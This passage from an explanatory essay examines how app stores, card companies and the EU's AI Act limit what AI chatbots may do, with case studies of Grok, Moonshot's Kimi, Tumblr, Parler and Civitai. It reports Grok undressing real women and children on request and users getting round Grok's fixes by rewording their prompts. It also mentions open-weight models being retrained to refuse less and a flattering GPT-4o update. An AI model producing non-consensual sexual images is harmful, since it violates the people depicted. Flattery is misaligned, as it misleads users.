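Altman's principle of treating adults like adults is a good argument for letting that woman have her story. She bears most of the risk, chiefly that she will come to depend on the chatbot, and adults make riskier choices every day. The argument is weaker for a user in crisis, and it fails when somebody else bears the harm. Even if the people who got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women were consenting adults, the women pictured had not agreed to it.

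Companies can't learn which refusals are justified by studying which ones users dislike. Zheng and colleagues found that people's actual motives for a request made almost no difference to how they felt about a refusal. A novelist who asks how a burglar gets past an alarm will be about as annoyed by a refusal as a burglar who asks the same thing. Dropping the least popular refusals will please both of them, but it ignores the interests of the people whose homes could be burgled.

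The Chinese company Moonshot limited its model's hacking abilities to protect such outsiders. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one still kept more than four fifths of the improvement.

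Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, as planned. It can't withdraw downloaded copies, which users may retrain to refuse less. Leaving material out of the training data gives those users less to recover, but 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download.

The decision contradicts the expectation that open-weight companies will compete by offering whatever proprietary ones refuse. Moonshot could have advertised the higher score, and security firms that test their clients' defences would have had a legitimate use for the extra skill. Losing that skill doesn't seem to have hurt the model's general standing. On 3 December it led all open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

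## App stores and payment companies as limits on what can be sold

Moonshot needed nobody's permission to publish its model's weights. But a company that wants its chatbot on people's phones usually has to meet Apple's or Google's rules, and it will struggle to charge for the chatbot without Visa and Mastercard. These companies are *gatekeepers*, meaning their rules determine which products can reach customers or be charged for.

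A gatekeeper influences which value configurations compete before any user makes a choice. Suppose a general assistant earns $100, of which $60 comes through the two app stores. A forbidden permissive setting would raise all of its income by 20%, to $120. If the stores then removed the app, only the 40% from elsewhere would remain, or $48. With a chance *q* of removal, the expected income is

120 − 72q,

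which beats $100 only if q is below about 28%. For a small companion app whose income would double, the same sum gives 200 − 120q, and the gamble pays up to a chance of 83%. In this invented example, the threat of removal restrains the mainstream company far more than the specialist. A company that sells only through its website can ignore the threat altogether.

Store rules also make it easier for a company to refuse some requests. A company whose AI won't edit photographs of strangers to make them look naked may lose users to a rival whose AI will, unless the store forbids both apps from doing it.

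### The rules that apply to chatbots

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* cover a chatbot's answers mainly through general rules on objectionable content and on material that users create. Google has a separate policy on AI-generated content that names chatbots, and its guidance makes developers responsible for what their apps generate.

| | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden material | Pornography, attacks on individuals or groups, anything "just plain creepy" | Offensive content, child exploitation, content that deceives people |
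| Developer's main duty | Filter what users post and let people block abusive users | Prevent the AI from generating forbidden material |
| Reporting | A way to report offensive content, with a timely response | A way to report it without leaving the app |
| Age | Honest answers to the questions that set the app's age rating | A content-rating questionnaire |
| Penalty | Rejection, removal, or expulsion from the developer programme | Rejection or removal |

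Apple tightened its rule on user-made content in June 2026. If Apple finds forbidden material, it will ask the developer to remove the material and provide a plan for complying in future. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) quotes the new text, which allows Apple to remove the app until the developer can show improvement, or immediately for "egregious or repeated behavior".

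Age ratings are milder than a ban because they only limit who can download an app. In 2023 Apple pressed the software company Blix to accept a 17+ rating, then the highest, for an app with ChatGPT-like features. Blix complained that Apple had not required this of similar apps. Microsoft's Bing, which also had a chatbot, was rated 17+ on the App Store but not on Google's store, according to MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+* (2023). Open Terms Archive's *Apple updates App Store rules on data use* reports that Apple has since required apps to restrict creators' content by age when it exceeds the app's declared rating.

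Many of these rules are deliberately vague. Apple tells developers that it will reject anything "over the line" and explains where the line is by borrowing a judge's remark about pornography, "I'll know it when I see it". A vague rule can cover kinds of abuse that Apple didn't foresee. But developers can't tell in advance how permissive an app may be, so cautious ones will stay well short of the limit.

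### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X found that Grok would edit photographs to undress the people in them. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that prompts as simple as "remove her clothes" worked. Grok posted the pictures, most of which showed women, publicly on X. According to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, a statement from Senator Ron Wyden's office, some showed women being abused or killed, and some showed children.

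The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok made 1.8 million posts with sexualised images of women over nine days, or 41% of the images it posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children over 11 days. It used an AI tool to classify a sample of 20,000 images, counted 12,995 as sexualised, and applied that share to a total of 4.6 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports these figures.

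With a sample that large, chance could move the estimate by only about 30,000 images either way, so the classifier's accuracy matters much more. The group's estimate of 23,000 images of children is less certain because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group didn't look at the prompts. The group's total therefore includes pictures of invented people and is not a count of victims.

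On 9 January three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X dealt with the problem. The senators warned that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claim in court that their stores are safer than letting people download apps directly. They also noted how quickly the companies had removed lawful apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

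Apple and Google did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment (*Democratic senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app stores*, 2026). Regulators acted directly against Musk's companies. Britain's Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.

Apple was meanwhile negotiating in private, as it described in a letter to the senators dated 30 January, which NBC News obtained in April. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple found that X and Grok both broke its rules and demanded a plan for moderating content. It rejected xAI's first update because the "changes didn't go far enough". After another round, it decided that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok had not, and warned that it might remove Grok. Apple approved a later version as substantially improved.

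The public saw only xAI's changes. On 9 January xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users. Engadget remarked that this turned the problem into a paid feature. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothes, even for subscribers. It also blocked Grok from generating such images of real people in places where they are illegal.

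MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) credits Apple with starting these changes, but this may overstate Apple's role, because several governments were pressing xAI in the same two weeks. The country-specific blocks look like a response to governments, since Apple's rule against sexual content in its store doesn't vary with national law in this way. Apple's influence is clearest in the later versions of the Grok app, which Apple's reviewers had to approve.

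After the changes, NBC News found in April that far fewer such images appeared on X, but Grok still produced similar ones when users reworded their prompts. X replied that it strictly prohibits undressing real people and monitors attempts to evade its safeguards.

Neither store removed Grok, so most people could download it throughout the scandal. As with xAI's animated companions, Grok's market share can't show whether the scandal attracted users or put them off.

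### The EU makes it illegal

The European Union has written into law part of what Apple had negotiated in private. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent (wording quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban also covers child sexual abuse material, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

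The Grok affair came in time to influence the law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban on nudification apps, and that the member states' governments first added one in March 2026. Parliament passed the final package in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

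The ban applies to general-purpose systems as well as to *nudification* apps, which are built to turn photographs of people into fake nudes. Euronews (2026) reports that under the agreement negotiators reached in May, developers of large models must build in safeguards against such images and are responsible if their systems produce them.

The law is narrower than Apple's rule in one respect. Many of Grok's pictures put women in bikinis or underwear, and such an image may show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. The ban would then not cover it, though Apple could still reject the app for offensive content. The Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on guidelines for applying the ban.

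On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also used its powers under the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that app stores are often the main way people get these apps. The Commission did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. But its requests for information show how useful gatekeepers are to a regulator, which can question two stores much faster than it can trace hundreds of small developers.

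### Tumblr and Parler

Apple had already removed the apps of two social networks, which led both to change what they allowed. In November 2018 it removed Tumblr, a blogging site with a large amount of pornography, after child sexual abuse images turned up on the site. Within weeks Tumblr banned nearly all adult content, most of it legal, and the app returned to the store.

The new policy went much further than the offence required. Apple's guidelines let an app show occasional adult content from a website if the app hides it until the user turns it on through that website. But a total ban was simpler to enforce, and Tumblr's owner, Verizon, also wanted advertisers, so the App Store may not have been the only reason for the ban. Visits to the site fell by almost 30% between December 2018 and February 2019, according to Similarweb. Many users had evidently come for the content that Tumblr banned,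 but Tumblr gave their preferences less weight than access to iPhones.

Tumblr allowed nudity again in 2022, under a new owner, but still banned depictions of sex acts. Its chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, wrote that app stores and card companies had made the site's earlier, more permissive policy impossible.

Google and Apple removed Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, from their app stores after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google removed it on 8 January because of posts inciting violence. Apple gave it 24 hours to produce a moderation plan and removed it the next day. Amazon then stopped hosting the site, which took it offline for weeks.

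When Parler returned to the App Store in May 2021, its iPhone app hid posts that its software had labelled as hate, while people using the website could click through and read them. An AI company could easily offer two sets of values in the same way, by giving its phone app stricter instructions than its website.

### Card companies and Civitai

A website that avoids the app stores still has to take payments. When a customer pays by card, the money passes through a processor and a bank that must follow Visa's or Mastercard's rules. The card networks can penalise the bank for a merchant's violations, and the bank passes that risk on to the processor and the merchant.

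Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models and the pictures they make, lost its card processing in May 2025. Many of its models could produce pornography, and some imitated celebrities. The site had tightened its rules the month before, citing pressure from payment companies, and in May it banned models and images of real people. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. Its processor still dropped the site because, according to Civitai, it was uncomfortable with AI-generated explicit content. Civitai continued to allow legal adult images of invented people and turned to other payment methods, including cryptocurrency.

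These changes affected two different kinds of content. Banning models of real people protected women who had never agreed to appear in pornography. Refusing payments because of explicit pictures of invented adults may have reduced the processor's risk, but it protected hardly anyone. The processor had little reason to separate the two, because telling them apart would have required inspecting the site closely.

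Thin profit margins help explain payment processors' caution. Suppose a processor keeps half a cent of each dollar, so that a site with $10 million in annual sales brings it $50,000 a year. A $200,000 fine would equal four years of that income. The processor can therefore expect to profit from keeping the site only if it thinks the yearly chance of such a fine is below 25%, or lower still if it has to pay staff to monitor the site.

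### What the gatekeepers gain and risk

App stores keep far more of each sale than payment companies do. Apple's standard commission on digital purchases has long been 30%, with a reduced rate of 15% for small developers and for subscriptions after the first year. At the standard rate, Apple earns $9 from a $30 monthly subscription. When xAI limited image editing to paying users, Apple would normally have earned a commission from anyone who subscribed on an iPhone to get the feature back.

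In May 2026 a coalition of 55 American groups accused both stores of "driving and profiting from" such abuse and asked state attorneys general to sue them. EPIC (2026), a privacy group in the coalition, says the stores offer dozens of apps that can be used for it.

Commission income probably doesn't explain much of Apple's patience with Grok. If half a million people paid $30 a month through Apple's store, Apple's commission would be $54 million a year, while its services bring in more than $100 billion. Commission income would better explain slow action against many small nudification apps, since removing them takes staff time and brings in nothing.

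Removing Grok carried other risks. X and xAI had sued Apple in August 2025, accusing it of favouring ChatGPT, and a ban would have given them another grievance to take to court. Millions of iPhone owners use X, and Musk has political allies who could have called a removal censorship.

Reputation and the law gave Apple reasons to be strict. Apple defends its control of the iPhone by arguing that its reviewers keep users safe, and it needs that argument in competition cases and in Congress. A scandal over images of children makes the argument harder to believe. In June 2026, the same week Apple tightened its rules, two senators reintroduced a bill to stop large platforms from favouring their own products, as MacRumors notes.

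A private threat let Apple demand changes without a public fight with Musk. But the secrecy meant that other developers couldn't learn what Apple required, and users couldn't tell that Apple had judged the app on their phones to be breaking its rules.

App stores also seem to be more patient with large apps. Apple gave Parler a day to respond, but negotiated with xAI over several rounds. The cases differ because Apple was acting days after the Capitol attack and feared further violence, though Grok's images were also doing harm every hour. Smaller developers may get little explanation. In *I don't understand the review*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the maker of a small chat app complains that Apple rejected an update in March 2026 for objectionable content that the developer couldn't identify. This is one person's account, and Apple rejected Grok's updates too, but xAI was able to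 negotiate with Apple.

### Why flattery and slant pass review

That rejection notice also shows how little a reviewer sees. It lists one review date, one version of the app and one device, an iPad Air. That is enough to catch a pornographic picture, which breaks the rule by itself, but a flattering answer seldom looks wrong in isolation. If an assistant tells the woman from the birthday dinner that her hurt is valid, the reviewer can't know whether the reassurance was deserved.

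Detecting slant in an AI's answers requires many answers and a standard to compare them with. For example, ChatGPT's memory had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations on its political answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, someone comparing two separate sets of answers would need about 1,100 in each. A reviewer who has to judge an app in a short session could not do this.

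The developer can also change the model on its own servers after the app is approved, without submitting a new version. OpenAI released and withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update this way.

Even a better test wouldn't help much without a rule to apply. Apple prohibits "false information and features", but its examples are inaccurate device data and fake location trackers. Google's ban on content that deceives people could cover an assistant that tells a founder his hopeless plan is brilliant, but nothing suggests that Google reads it that way. Apple also promises to support "all points of view", provided that apps respect users who disagree, so its store can carry both conservative and progressive chatbots.

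App stores also receive more complaints about some harms than others. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself knows somebody has wronged her, and a journalist can describe the picture. Someone misled by a flattering assistant seldom finds out, so she rarely has a reason to report it.

A store could require developers to publish the results of a standard sycophancy test, as Apple already makes them declare what data their apps collect. Customers would see the results, and reviewers would not have to judge any app's advice. Outsiders would need to check the results.

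### Ways round the gates

The simplest way around an app store is a website. Apple's guidelines tell developers whose ideas don't suit the store that "there is always the open Internet". On the day the EU ban on nudification took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible there, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites drew more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. The only site that seemed to have closed was under Estonian law. One day is too short to judge a law, but removing every such app from both stores would not have affected these sites.

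Android users can also install apps from outside Google's store, and Apple has to accept rival app stores in the EU and Japan. Apple checks the apps in those stores against a shorter list of rules, which doesn't include its ban on pornography.

Downloadable models are the hardest to control. Once someone has an image model on her own computer, no store reviews what it makes and no card company handles a payment. She needs suitable equipment and some skill, which keeps most people away but prevents casual abuse better than it stops a determined person. X's users digitally undressed so many strangers partly because they only had to type one short sentence.

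### Whether two companies should decide

Apple and Google decide which apps most phone owners can easily install, and nobody elected them. Their rules can remove lawful speech, as happened on Tumblr. Governments can also use the stores to remove apps they couldn't legally ban, and the senators cite the immigration apps as an example. If a government wanted chatbots to stop criticising it, pressuring two store owners would be easier than pressuring every developer.

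App stores argue that a shop may choose its stock, that their customers include parents and children, and that people who want something else can use the web. This defense is stronger for chatbots than for most apps, because a text conversation works almost as well in a browser. An American with an iPhone has no other app store but can open any chatbot's website in seconds. Apple's rules therefore mainly affect which value configurations are convenient to use and which ones people come across by chance.

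An app banned from a store can still reach users through the open internet, but a website that loses its card processing has no comparable alternative, since cryptocurrency is too much trouble for most customers. Visa and Mastercard also have less direct contact with the public than an app store does, so a banned merchant may not even learn whose rule it broke.

For images of real people, the EU's approach answers much of the objection. Elected politicians debated the ban, it depends on whether the person shown consented, and a company can contest a fine in court. But the ban took effect almost a year after the Grok scandal, whereas Apple forced changes to the app within weeks. No such law in the EU or the United States forbids explicit stories about invented adults to adult users, so the limit there depends on how cautious app stores and payment companies are.
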